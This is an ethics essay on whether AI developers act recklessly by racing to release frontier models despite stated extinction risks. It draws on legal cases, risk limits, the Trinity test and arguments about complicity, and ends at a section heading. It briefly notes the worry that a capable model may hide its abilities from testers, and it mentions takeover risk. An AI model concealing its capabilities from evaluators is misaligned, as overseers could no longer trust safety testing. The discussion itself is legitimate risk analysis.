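Häggström imagines riding in a taxi with two close relatives. A drawbridge ahead has begun to lift, and the driver offers to jump the gap. Any sane passenger would decline, since the jump would save five minutes and have a 1 per cent chance of killing all four people in the car.

Häggström thinks Sam Altman faced a similar decision about GPT-5. Releasing it would give millions of people a useful product, at some risk that it would seize control from humans and perhaps kill everyone. Häggström notes three differences, all of which he thinks give Altman a stronger duty of restraint than the driver has. First, nobody has a reliable figure for the risk from GPT-5. Second, more is at stake on both sides, since a useful product is worth more than five minutes and eight billion lives are worth more than four. Third, the driver asks his passengers beforehand, whereas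 Altman asked few or none of the people he might endanger.

He has a strong argument about permission, but the missing figure could strengthen or weaken his case, because an unknown risk may be far below 1 per cent. Many people who fear AI in the long run would have thought it very unlikely that GPT-5 itself would kill everyone. Häggström's own estimate, well into double-digit percentages, is for continued AI development, not a single model. The analogy therefore fits a driver who plans to jump every open bridge in the city better than one who jumps once.

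Häggström calls it "untenable" to suppose that the developers are unaware of the risk. In interviews in 2023 Altman described the worst case as "lights out for all of us", and Dario Amodei of Anthropic put the risk at 10 to 25 per cent. Amodei's range matters because signing the extinction statement did not show how large he thought the risk was.

Häggström suggests other reasons why they carry on: a belief that someone else would do it anyway, a belief that their own company ought to get there first, confidence that they can solve the safety problem in time, and commercial pressure. He adds that explaining behaviour does not automatically excuse it. This is right, although the belief that one's own company ought to be first would justify carrying on if it were true. The history he gives is discouraging. DeepMind's founders wanted to build superintelligence for everyone's benefit, OpenAI's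 founders distrusted DeepMind, and the founders of Anthropic and xAI distrusted OpenAI. Each group added a competitor to the race while meaning to improve the outcome.

Developers can also answer that they test their models before release. Under OpenAI's 2023 framework, staff rated a model's abilities in cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and autonomy, and the highest rating determined what the company could do with it. Häggström objects that testers can try only a small share of the situations a model will meet, that a capable model may hide what it can do, and that staff have to work with the model before they know whether it is dangerous. His conclusion that the procedure is "strictly speaking, useless" seems too strong, since an imperfect test can still catch some dangers. But if the tests miss an unknown share of the dangers, a company cannot use them to show that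 the risk is below any particular figure.

### The Faust parameter and accumulated risk

In February 2023 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *Should GPT exist?*, defined a person's "Faust parameter" as the highest probability of existential catastrophe they would accept so that everyone could learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions. Aaronson, who was then working on safety at OpenAI, confessed that his own "might be as high as 0.02", or 2 per cent.

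Häggström restates this as a rule for policy, under which a risk of extinction below 2 per cent is not a good enough reason to halt AI development. Aaronson's original definition is narrower. It covers only the risk one would accept in exchange for one enormous benefit, which a better chatbot would not provide. A few weeks after giving that definition, Aaronson pointed out in *Why am I not terrified of AI?* that the number was not a forecast. He then gave a forecast, also about 2 per cent, for the chance that the race to build generative AI would play a central part in human extinction. He thought it at least as likely to play a central part in saving humanity, and favoured going on "with extreme caution".

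Häggström warns against applying the parameter to one release at a time. If 2 per cent is acceptable for GPT-5, it is presumably acceptable for GPT-6 and GPT-7, and for every new version of Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek. If each release carries a 2 per cent risk, the chance of a catastrophe over *n* releases is 1 − 0.98ⁿ. That is 18 per cent after 10 releases, and it passes 50 per cent at the 35th.

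For 35 releases to carry a total risk of no more than 2 per cent, each could carry a risk of only about 1 in 1,700. Competition makes such a limit hard to keep, since no company controls how many models its rivals release. If five developers each release one model with a 2 per cent risk, together they impose a risk of nearly 10 per cent on everyone.

The calculation treats the risk from each release as independent, which may be wrong. Suppose the 2 per cent reflects uncertainty about a single fact, whether models trained by present methods turn against people once they reach a certain level of ability. Then 35 models at that level are hardly more dangerous than one, because if the first is safe, the rest are too. But developers release new models because they are more capable than the old ones, so each may bring a danger that earlier models could not have revealed. The true total is probably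 between 2 per cent and Häggström's figure of about 50 per cent, if the 2 per cent is right.

### When the gamble comes off

OpenAI released GPT-5 that August, and OpenAI and its rivals have since released many stronger models. Humanity has survived, but that doesn't show the developers were right to go ahead. A driver who jumps the bridge without asking his passengers wrongs them even if he lands safely, because he had to decide before he knew how the jump would end. Under the *Model Penal Code*, recklessly putting someone in danger of death or serious injury is an offence even if everyone escapes unhurt. The safe landing matters a great deal, because it means the driver isn't to blame for four deaths, but it doesn't make the jump acceptable.

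A safe release is also weak evidence that the risk was low. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that every release carries a 2 per cent risk and that no release carries any. After one safe release, the probability that the risk is 2 per cent falls from 50 to 49.5 per cent. After 35 safe releases, it falls to 33 per cent. If OpenAI had good reason in August 2025 to think that the risk from GPT-5 was negligible, that reason would have justified the release even if it had gone badly.

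### Recklessness has no fixed percentage

The law sets no fixed probability at which disregarding a risk becomes reckless, because the purpose of taking the risk and the stakes also matter. A 2 per cent risk of death may be acceptable in surgery, but a driver who took the same risk of killing a pedestrian to get home for a football match would be reckless. A small risk may also be too low to support a civil claim, as a German court considered a flood risk of about 1 per cent to be in *Lliuya v. RWE*.

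The Supreme Court of Pennsylvania did mention a percentage in *Commonwealth v. Malone* (1946). James Malone, aged 17, had a revolver with five chambers and one cartridge. He suggested to his friend William Long, aged 13, that they play "Russian Poker", a form of Russian roulette, and Long replied, "I don't care; go ahead". Malone held the gun against Long's side and pulled the trigger three times. The third pull fired the shot that killed Long. Malone testified that he had loaded the chamber next to the one in the firing position and had not expected the gun to go off. The jury accepted that he did not mean to kill Long but still convicted him of second-degree murder, and the court upheld the conviction.

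The court called the consequences "at least sixty per cent certain", presumably because Malone's three pulls used up three of the gun's five chambers. (If he had spun the cylinder before each pull, the chance would have been 1 − 0.8³, or 49 per cent.) The court was describing what he did, not setting a minimum level of risk. A single pull would have carried a 20 per cent chance of death, and it is hard to believe the judges would have found that acceptable. They stressed that the act was "uncalled-for", so there was no benefit to weigh against the danger, and they compared it to firing a gun into a crowd.

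A developer has a much better purpose than Malone, and usually a lower estimate of the risk, so the case is a poor precedent for convicting one of murder. It is more useful for deciding whether an AI disaster would be an accident. The trial judge told the jury that they could not convict Malone if the death was accidental. The Supreme Court of Pennsylvania called this an error, because Malone pulled the trigger intentionally, though Long's death may have been an accident. A developer likewise releases a model on purpose, even if it hopes that nothing will go wrong.

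### The Learned Hand formula

American judges have a rough formula for negligence. It comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*, a case about a barge that broke from its moorings in New York Harbor and sank with its cargo of flour after its attendant had been away for 21 hours. The judge, Learned Hand (1947), wrote that an owner's duty depends on the probability of harm (*P*), the size of the loss (*L*) and the burden of adequate precautions (*B*). An owner who omits a precaution is negligent if *B* is less than *P* × *L*. Suppose a barge and its cargo are worth $100,000 and have a 1 per cent chance of sinking if left unattended. *P* × *L* is then $1,000, so an owner who sends the attendant home is negligent if this saves $300, but not if it saves $3,000.

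With AI, *L* is so large that even a tiny *P* seems to require expensive precautions. Häggström calculates that a one-in-a-million risk of killing eight billion people amounts to 8,000 expected deaths. At $10 million a life, roughly the value US agencies use, this comes to $80 billion. A 1 per cent risk amounts to 80 million expected deaths and $800 trillion, about seven times what the world produces in a year.

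Using the formula properly requires estimating how much of the risk a precaution would remove. Suppose six more months of testing would cost a developer $50 billion and cut the risk from 1 per cent to 0.99 per cent. That would save 800,000 expected lives, worth $8 trillion. But if a rival released an equally dangerous model in the meantime, the delay might not save any lives.

Häggström himself hesitates to rely on expected deaths when the probability is as low as one in a million. Multiplying a tiny chance by an immense loss is the reasoning of Pascal's wager, in which the slightest chance of eternal reward outweighs any earthly sacrifice, and decision theorists still argue about whether it is sound. Counting future people makes the problem worse. The philosopher Nick Bostrom conservatively estimates that 10¹⁶ people could yet live on Earth, which turns the 8,000 expected deaths into 10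 billion. On some of Bostrom's larger estimates, even a risk of 10⁻³⁰ would mean trillions of expected deaths, and Häggström thinks that anyone who crosses a street has a greater chance than that of setting off a global catastrophe.

This is a good reason not to take the $80 billion literally. It does not help someone who puts the risk at 2 or 10 per cent, because people routinely buy insurance against such odds. Hand did not expect courts to do exact sums either. He used algebra to bring the idea "into relief". He held only that the barge should have had an attendant aboard during daylight working hours, unless the attendant had an excuse for being absent.

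### Limits for risks that people impose on others

Regulators sometimes fix limits in advance. In 2001 Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), set out its own in *Reducing risks, protecting people*, which sorts risks into unacceptable, tolerable and broadly acceptable. HSE will not allow an unacceptable risk, whatever the benefits, unless there are exceptional reasons. Operators may run a tolerable risk if they keep it as low as is reasonably practicable. In 2025 HSE said it did not intend to change these principles.

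HSE states its limits as yearly risks, so an estimate for a decade has to be converted to a yearly one. The Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger's estimate is "more than 10 per cent within a decade". If the yearly risk *r* is constant, a 10 per cent risk over ten years means that (1 − *r*)¹⁰ = 0.9, so *r* is about 1.05 per cent, or 1 in 95.

| HSE's limits | Chance per year | How many times larger 1.05% a year is |
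|---|---|---|
| Most a worker should face of being killed | 1 in 1,000 | 10 |
| Most for an industrial accident that kills 50 or more people | 1 in 5,000 | 52 |
| Most a member of the public should face of being killed | 1 in 10,000 | 105 |
| Broadly acceptable risk of death | 1 in 1,000,000 | 10,500 |

If the catastrophe killed everyone, each person's risk of dying would be about 1 per cent a year, a hundred times the most that HSE thinks anyone may impose on the public "in the wider interest of society". A risk of 1 per cent per decade would still be ten times that limit, which is about 0.1 per cent per decade. To be broadly acceptable, the risk would have to be below 0.001 per cent per decade.

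These limits do not bind AI developers. HSE describes them as guidelines to be interpreted with common sense, and it designed its limit on accidents that kill many people for large industrial sites. It also accepts that what is tolerable may differ "in peace or war", which a developer might cite if it thinks it is racing a hostile state. But an estimate like Hubinger's is so far above the limits that a developer who accepts it needs an exceptional reason to go ahead, not merely a good product.

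### The Trinity test

Scientists have gone ahead before despite fearing that they might destroy the world. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller suggested that an atomic bomb might heat the air enough to fuse nitrogen nuclei and start a reaction that would spread through the whole atmosphere. Robert Oppenheimer, soon to lead the Los Alamos laboratory, told his superior, Arthur Compton, about the worry. Hans Bethe, who later headed the laboratory's theoretical division, calculated that the reaction was extremely unlikely. The United States exploded the first bomb in the Trinity test in July 1945.

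People disagree about how much doubt remained. In a 1991 interview transcribed by Horgan (2015) in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, Bethe said that he had been completely certain, and that Compton had kept worrying because he had not seen the calculations. However, Wiescher and Langanke (2024) write in *Manhattan Project astrophysics* that scientists could not rule out igniting the atmosphere, because nobody had yet measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse. Physicists at Oak Ridge National Laboratory measured this in the 1950s and found fusion even less likely than the theorists had assumed.

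Compton may have set a limit. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes a 1959 magazine feature in which the novelist Pearl Buck wrote that Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of vaporising the Earth had been more than about three in a million. She wrote that the calculated figure was slightly lower. (Horgan gives it as one in three million.) Bethe said that Buck had misunderstood Compton and that there had never been any such probability, because ignition was impossible.

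If Buck was right, Compton's limit was more than 6,000 times stricter than Aaronson's. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so Compton's limit amounted to roughly 7,000 expected deaths, close to the 8,000 that troubled Häggström. Buck also quotes Compton as saying, "Better to accept the slavery of the Nazis than to run the chance" of ending mankind. By Buck's account, Compton did not think even a race against Hitler justified a higher risk.

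Häggström compares Trinity with the release of GPT-4. He quotes a Los Alamos report in which three physicists found ignition of the atmosphere unlikely, but wanted further work because their argument was complex and lacked experimental support. In its GPT-4 report, OpenAI judged that the model was probably not yet capable of copying itself and gathering resources, and also called for further research. The wording is very similar, but the physicists wrote their report in 1946, a year after the test, so their caveat is weak evidence of what the people in charge believed beforehand. The physicists could also compare the energy the reaction would produce with the energy the hot air would radiate away, making pessimistic assumptions about anything they had not measured, whereas nobody has a similar way to calculate whether an AI will turn against people.

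Good physicists can also get calculations badly wrong. In 1954 the American designers of the Castle Bravo bomb expected a yield of 6 megatons and got 15. *Which Future?* (Nielsen, 2026) recounts that the fallout caused many deaths and exposed more than a thousand people to serious radiation. Max Tegmark, who organised the pause letter, wants AI companies to calculate what he calls the "Compton constant", the probability that they will lose control of a superintelligence. According to PC Gamer's *AI experts are calling for safety calculations akin to Compton's A-bomb tests*, his own estimate is 90 per cent.

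### Opinions and measurements

Tegmark's 90 per cent is 45 times Aaronson's 2 per cent, which suggests that neither is much like a measurement. In *On being wrong about AI*, Aaronson made fun of his own number, claiming to have reached it by the "rigorous Bayesian methodology" of taking the geometric mean of the 50 per cent that his friends in the AI safety world might think sane and the 0.1 per cent that his other friends might. In a later post, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, about the book of the same name, he admitted that he had not seen as far ahead as its writers and ought to update his views.

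The joke contains a mistake that people could easily make seriously. Someone who thinks the two groups of friends are equally likely to be right should take the ordinary average of their figures, which is 25 per cent, not 2. Reaching 2 per cent requires being about 96 per cent sure that the unworried friends are right. Uncertainty about the risk is therefore not a reason to treat it as small.

Nobody can show that AI exceeds HSE's limit as an engineer could for a chemical plant. But blame for recklessness depends largely on what a person believed. If the taxi driver thinks he has a 10 to 25 per cent chance of crashing, and jumps, he is willing to risk his passengers' lives for the sake of five minutes, even if his figure is a guess and the true chance was one in a million. Amodei can say that his estimate was only an opinion, but he still held it. A criminal court applying the *Model Penal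 Code* would also require the risk to be real. Häggström would require developers to show that the risk is small before a release.

### Benefits and delay

Aaronson wrote that curiosity and wonder were central to why he wanted language models to exist, which is a weak reason for putting other people's lives at risk. But he also argued that holding back can be dangerous. He thought the chance of an existential catastrophe in the coming century was well above 2 per cent even without AI, because of nuclear war, climate change and other threats, and he hoped that AI might help. He gave the example of the campaigners against nuclear power in the 1970s and 1980s, who felt sure they were saving the world but, in his view, made it burn more fossil fuel.

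This is a reasonable argument for building advanced AI eventually, but a weaker one for building it fast. The taxi would have crossed the bridge five minutes later anyway, and most of the benefits of AI would still come if developers took longer. The time might be worth a lot, since about 60 million people die each year and a powerful AI might save some of them. But if waiting a year lowered the risk of extinction by one percentage point, it would save 80 million of the world's eight billion people in expectation, which is more than an AI would save by preventing every death that year. The argument for waiting fails if the delay would not lower the risk, either because developers would waste the year or because a less careful rival would take the lead.

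### Consent

People accept far greater risks when they have agreed to them, as patients do before an operation. At first glance, Häggström thinks Altman would need his informed consent too. But nobody could carry out a large project if every person had a veto. Without a veto, some people would bear the risk without agreeing to it, which the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, whom Häggström cites, would not call informed consent. Häggström therefore asks instead for collective consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters know the subject well.

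Aaronson anticipated a version of this complaint. He wrote that nobody gave earlier entrepreneurs the right to release the printing press, electric power or the car, and that one could equally ask what right anyone has to take chatbots away from their current users. He has a point about ordinary products. But a person who signs up for a chatbot accepts a risk only for herself, and the makers of the first printing presses, unlike some AI developers, had not told the public that their technology might kill everyone.

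Britain has made decisions about an imposed risk without asking for each person's consent. Parliament discussed reports on the danger that industrial installations at Canvey Island, on the Thames, posed to people living nearby. After improvements, ministers judged the risk just tolerable, and the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) based its limit for accidents with many deaths on that case. The UK government's *Managing risks to the public* similarly advises decision makers to take explicit steps to involve the public, alongside their technical analysis. An AI developer could submit its own risk estimates to a legislature and wait for an answer before releasing its next model. Being unable to ask eight billion people is a poor excuse for a company to estimate the risk, choose the limit and decide that the benefits are worth it by itself.

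## A researcher resigns and a colleague stays: taking part when others would do it anyway

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and gave his reasons in seven posts on X. He had worked on pretraining, the first stage of training a language model, for three years, at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives" by racing to build a self-improving superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people.

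Coxon found a different fault in each company. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, he said that many people at OpenAI had not taken in how much was at stake. He said people at Anthropic had, but they believed that no rival would act as responsibly as they would, so they had to get there first. Coxon asked researchers at the laboratories whether they should put their heads down because "it's happening anyway".

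Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to act as people intend), replied that Coxon was correct. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes the reply. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 per cent. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and that one was not clearly on the way.

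Hubinger did not resign, and his reply gave no reason for staying. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, interpreted him as accepting that stopping would hand the lead to whoever worries least. In an earlier comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, Hubinger defended Anthropic but did not explain why he stays. He called the company "very good", while reminding readers that he worked there, and said that its founders had an explicitly altruistic purpose.

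Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, wrote in a personal capacity that developers believe their technology could cause human extinction, and that senior staff tend to be the most worried. He said he works on safety there because he hopes his research will make that less likely. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that a third researcher, Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

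The blogger paddo (2026) reports in *I Agree With Jacob* that Anthropic's official response was a statement to CBS about the strength of its safeguards. The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told CNN that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed.

Coxon is a better witness to what his colleagues believed than to any misconduct. He had been at Anthropic for only four months, and he said in an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had not seen it compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He feared that it would, because a company under pressure to race has to cut corners. He left two months before he would have received any Anthropic shares, though he still held shares in OpenAI. His short stay matters less than it might have, because his colleagues confirmed his central claim about their beliefs. Hubinger stayed at Anthropic even though he agreed with Coxon about the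 danger.

### Anthropic's reasons for building

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) explained why Anthropic builds frontier models, the most capable that exist. He wrote that not building AI would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers, while building it too fast would be reckless. Anthropic's middle way was to start a "race to the top", in which companies compete on safety. Amodei also called for developers to slow down together.

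In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) described how this race should work. Anthropic publishes its safety methods, which other companies can adopt. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of some responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then almost always take more interest in the practice. He thinks Anthropic can in this way make the overall risk from AI lower than it would be without the company.

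He concedes that although a company in the lead has more influence on its rivals, being ahead also speeds up the field. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

Marks gave a less flattering explanation, that developers in general continue because of commercial incentives and because they believe less responsible rivals would abuse the technology or build it less safely. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, also pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. The profit motive is a reason to want more evidence than Amodei's word, though it doesn't make his argument wrong.

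### The replaceability argument

"It's happening anyway" is short for the replaceability argument, the claim that taking part makes no difference because someone else would do the same thing, perhaps worse. Governments use it too. The week Coxon resigned, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that America could not pause because China would not, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*.

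The difference between "the same thing" and "perhaps worse" matters a lot. If a replacement would do exactly the same, neither leaving nor staying does any good. If the replacement would do worse, staying prevents some harm, which is a reason to stay. Amodei argues that Anthropic makes things better, so he has to show that the world would be in more danger without his company, not just that his rivals would carry on.

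The best-known example in philosophy comes from Bernard Williams's half of *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973). George has just earned a doctorate in chemistry. He is in poor health, has small children and cannot find work. An older colleague can get him a job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons, but the colleague points out that the laboratory will continue whether or not George joins, and that the next candidate has no such scruples and would pursue the research more zealously.

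A utilitarian, who judges acts only by their consequences, would tell George to take the job. Williams doubted that this was the right answer, and certainly didn't think it was obvious. He held that each of us is specially responsible for our own actions, and that a man who must drop his deepest commitments whenever other people's plans make it useful has lost his integrity.

But Williams did not think integrity always outweighs the consequences. In his companion example, a captain is about to shoot twenty captives and offers to free nineteen if a visitor called Jim shoots the other. Williams thought Jim probably should. If Anthropic's presence saved millions of lives in expectation, its researchers would be more like Jim than George, and a researcher who left to avoid complicity would be open to criticism.

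Williams also told his readers what would happen if George refused, but an AI researcher has to guess who would replace her, how much the replacement would achieve, and how rival companies would respond.

### An illustrative sum

Suppose AI has a 10 per cent chance of killing all eight billion people alive, which comes to 800 million expected deaths. One firm is deciding whether to leave the race. The figures below are invented and show only how the answer depends on the effect of leaving.

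| If the firm leaves, rivals ... | Total risk | Change in expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Feel less pressure and take slightly more care | 9.9% | 8 million fewer |
| Carry on exactly as before | 10% | None |
| Include a less careful one that takes the lead | 10.1% | 8 million more |

Ignoring a change of 0.1 percentage points would be wrong, even though it is only a hundredth of the total risk and nobody could detect it. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit warned against ignoring small chances when they affect very many people. He imagined engineers who disregard any one-in-a-million chance that a component of a nuclear power station will cause a catastrophe on a given day. With enough components in enough stations, there would soon be a catastrophe. A firm makes the same mistake when it dismisses its share of the risk because that share is tiny.

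Nobody knows whether leaving would raise or lower the risk. Suppose a chief executive thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that leaving would lower it by 0.1 percentage points and a 40 per cent chance that it would raise it by the same amount. On average, leaving then prevents 1.6 million deaths. But if a less careful rival would make the possible increase 0.3 points, leaving causes 4.8 million deaths on average. Two honest people who disagree only about the size of that increase could therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether to leave.

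An executive who argues that his company makes a 10 per cent risk slightly smaller has accepted that the risk is about 10 per cent, so he is not pleading ignorance. His defence depends on a prediction about what his rivals would do without him, and people who know just as much about the danger dispute that prediction.

### How good is the prediction?

Nobody can observe a world without Anthropic, so the evidence is indirect. Amodei's story about recruits is some evidence that good practices spread, but the people who tell it work for the company, and it doesn't show how much risk those practices remove. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complained that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their jobs.

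People who distrusted existing developers have already added several competitors to the race. Coxon thought Anthropic's fear of rivals could go too far, and said it sometimes felt like "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China. It is easy to share this fear when your salary and stock depend on going ahead.

If two companies each stay in the race because each believes the other is less careful, at least one of them is wrong. We can't infer which one from the disagreement alone, and the more careful company may be right to stay. But each should expect its rival to be making the same argument with the same confidence.

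If Anthropic withdrew while in the lead, its rivals would have less reason to hurry, but one of them could take first place. Its lead makes both effects larger, so predicting their combined result matters more but is no easier.

Amodei's comparison is also too broad to justify everything his company does. He compares a world with Anthropic to one without it, but Anthropic has more options than racing and closing. It could keep selling its current models, do safety research on them and release new ones only after a rival had released something as powerful. Suppose Anthropic's research and example lower the total risk by 0.3 percentage points, while its racing raises it by 0.1. The company would then make the world safer overall but still impose 8 million expected deaths that it could avoid by going more slowly. Amodei could reply that Anthropic would have less influence if it fell behind its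 rivals. He believes this, though he also says that the race to the top would still work to some extent.

The *Model Penal Code* gives a defence to people whose otherwise criminal conduct they believed necessary to prevent a greater harm. For offences that require only recklessness, it withdraws this defence from anyone who was reckless in judging the conduct necessary or in bringing about the situation. A court applying that rule to a developer would ask how carefully the developer had tested its prediction about rivals, and whether it had helped create the race it cites as a defence.

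Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist, joined the Manhattan Project because he feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb and thought only an Allied bomb could deter Hitler from using it. Late in 1944 he learned that the Germans had abandoned their effort, and he left Los Alamos because his reason for taking part was gone. The United States tested its bomb seven months later, so his departure probably made no difference to the outcome. In a 1985 essay, *Leaving the Bomb Project*, he recalled that some colleagues stayed out of scientific curiosity, some because they hoped the bomb would save American lives, and some because they feared for their careers. AI developers are unlikely to get as clear a signal to stop as Rotblat did, because there will probably always be some careless rival. A developer who wants to follow his example would have to decide in advance what evidence about its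 rivals would make it stop. Amodei's condition for stopping is about whether anyone can build AI safely, so it could go unmet even if Anthropic's participation was making matters worse.

### Making no difference to a shared harm

Even if leaving is predicted to change nothing, the firm may still be doing wrong. Jonathan Glover examined this kind of excuse in a 1975 paper, *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*. A hundred armed bandits raid a village where a hundred people are eating lunch, and each bandit takes one person's bowl of beans, plainly harming that person. The next week they feel guilty, so each takes a single bean from every bowl instead. Nobody notices one missing bean, so each bandit believes he has harmed no one, although the villagers are just as hungry as they were the first time.

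Glover answered that a harm too small to notice still counts as a fraction of the whole. If a hundred bandits together take a hundred lunches, each has done, on average, one lunch's worth of harm. This is a good reply to a firm that calls its contribution negligible, but a weaker one to a firm that expects a rival to take its place, because the villagers lose just as much if another bandit replaces the one who stays out.

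Glover considered what else a refusal might bring about in that case, such as its effect on other people's willingness to take part. He also discussed what he called the Solzhenitsyn principle, after the Russian novelist's advice that a person may let lies rule the world, but not through him. Glover did not think this principle could justify refusing regardless of the harm to other people. A principle that mattered more than any number of lives would be very hard to defend in Jim's case, where refusing would mean the deaths of nineteen captives he could have saved.

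Parfit went further than Glover. In his version, a thousand torturers each press a button that increases the pain of a thousand victims by an amount too slight to feel, but together the presses cause agony. Parfit concluded that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, even if the act alone harms nobody.

He needed a rule for who belongs to the group, since otherwise one could add harmless bystanders to it. He proposed that the group is the smallest one whose members could have prevented the harm if they had all acted differently. If five laboratories are racing and the danger remains as long as any of them continues, it ends only when all five stop, so all five belong to the group. None can excuse itself by saying that the other four would have kept the danger going anyway.

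The case would be different if one of the five were making the race safer. None of Parfit's torturers reduces the victims' pain by taking part. A laboratory that really lowered the risk would be more like someone who joins the torturers to turn some of the dials down, and we might admire that person if the dials did go down. So although a developer can't defend itself well by saying that its taking part makes no difference, saying that it makes the race safer may be a good defence, but only if that is true or the developer at least has good grounds for believing it.

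### Complicity

The philosopher Christopher Kutz argued in *Complicity* (2000) that people are accountable for a harm others cause if they intentionally take part in causing it, however much or little difference they make. His main example is the Allied bombing of Dresden in 1945. So many aircrews took part that the firestorm would have been about as deadly if any one crew had not flown, yet each airman meant to do his part in the raid.

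Kutz's principle applies fairly easily inside a company. A researcher who trains a frontier model intends to do her part in building it, even though she hopes it will do no harm. If releasing the model is wrong, she cannot excuse herself by saying that the others would have finished it without her. The principle determines who shares in a wrong but doesn't establish that the release was one, so she can still dispute that.

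Kutz's account is harder to apply between companies. Anthropic's staff do not mean to do their part in a joint project with OpenAI, and would presumably be glad if OpenAI gave up. Kutz recognised that many harms, such as damage to the ozone layer, come from people who act separately, and that his account applies less well to these. So it gives a stronger reason to hold a researcher accountable for her employer's releases than for the race as a whole.

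Chiara Lepora, a doctor who had worked for Médecins Sans Frontières, and the philosopher Robert Goodin wrote about degrees of complicity in *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013). Roughly, they multiply the badness of the main wrong by how responsible the person is for contributing and by how much the contribution matters, then add something if the person shares the wrongdoer's purpose. Responsibility depends on whether the person acted voluntarily and knew what he was contributing to. They do not excuse someone merely because the wrong would have happened anyway, since a contribution that could have been essential is enough to make someone complicit.

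On this account, Hubinger's candour counts against him in one way, because it shows he knows what may go wrong. But his work aims to prevent the disaster, so he doesn't share the purpose of anyone who would risk it for profit. How much he contributes to the risk depends on whether his research does more to make Anthropic's models safer than to speed the company up.

Lepora and Goodin also hold that a person can be complicit and still be right to take part. One of their cases is the camps in Zaire after the 1994 Rwandan genocide, where aid agencies fed and treated refugees while the killers ran the camps and diverted some of the aid. The French section of Médecins Sans Frontières left, and other agencies stayed because their patients would have died without them. Both knew who controlled the camps. The comparison with Coxon and Hubinger is imperfect because the agencies had not created the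 danger. They could also see the patients they were helping, whereas a safety researcher has only some chance of saving anyone.

### Executives, capability researchers and safety researchers

The calculation about a firm leaving the race applies most directly to the people who can make it leave or slow down. Amodei decides, with his board, what Anthropic trains and when to release it. He can't say that somebody else at the company would have made the same decision, because making it is his job. A board that would dismiss a cautious chief executive would share the blame. He also has the most influence over the prediction his defence depends on, because he can pay people to test it and publish what they find.

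An individual researcher controls much less than a firm does. Suppose a firm's exit would prevent 8 million expected deaths and a thousand researchers contribute equally to its progress. Each researcher's share is 8,000 of those deaths. If one researcher leaves and the firm hires someone 1 per cent less productive, her departure prevents only 80. (If leaving would make the world more dangerous, her departure would add 80 by the same arithmetic.) Being replaceable greatly reduces the effect of leaving, but 80 deaths would be a serious matter in any other job.

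The defence that others would do the work anyway is weakest for capability researchers, who make models more powerful. Their work speeds up the race directly, and unlike safety researchers, they cannot say that its purpose is to reduce the danger. The best of them are also hard to replace, which is why companies pay them so much. It would be odd for a researcher to tell her employer that nobody else could do her job and then defend her work by saying that someone else would do it. Resigning does not undo earlier work either. Coxon was a capability researcher, and his three years of pretraining research helped build the models he warned about, though he can say that he stopped when he concluded that the work was wrong.

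Safety researchers are in the opposite position to George. If Marks resigned, his replacement might care less about safety, and Anthropic might release its models anyway with worse safeguards. That is a good reason to stay if the company acts on its safety team's findings. But safety research can also make a model easier to sell. Safety researchers helped develop the method of training models on people's ratings of their answers, which also made chatbots pleasant to use. A respected safety team may also reassure customers and recruits, some of whom would otherwise have stayed away. A researcher who has never delayed a release or changed a training run should ask whether she is only making the company look safer.

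Staff of every kind can also speak out. Coxon's posts drew more than 100 million views within days. According to Lichtenberg, a similar resignation message from Jan Leike of OpenAI in 2024 drew about 6 million, and one from Mrinank Sharma of Anthropic in February 2026 drew about 1 million. Lichtenberg cautions that a large audience doesn't make a claim more credible. Coxon could not have counted on such an audience when he resigned, and most people who leave will not get one. The blogger paddo thinks Coxon's warning spread because people still working at the laboratories confirmed it. If so, it owed much of its effect to Hubinger, who could tell the public what Anthropic's staff believed partly because he still worked there.

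## Developers ask to be slowed down together: does seeking an agreement excuse continuing?

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown that would bind every company, if one became necessary. According to Fortune (2026), Dario Amodei signed it, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. The Decoder reported that the signatories wrote that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. Amodei had not signed the 2023 letter about the race, so this signature is better evidence that he thinks competition makes restraint harder.

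A developer who signs such a statement and keeps racing can offer a new defence, admitting the danger and the race but arguing that stopping alone would achieve little and that seeking an agreement is more useful. The agreement need not be drastic. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, as writing that he and most of the signatories he knew wanted a temporary slowdown, to a pace still much faster than today's.

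### OpenAI's two pauses

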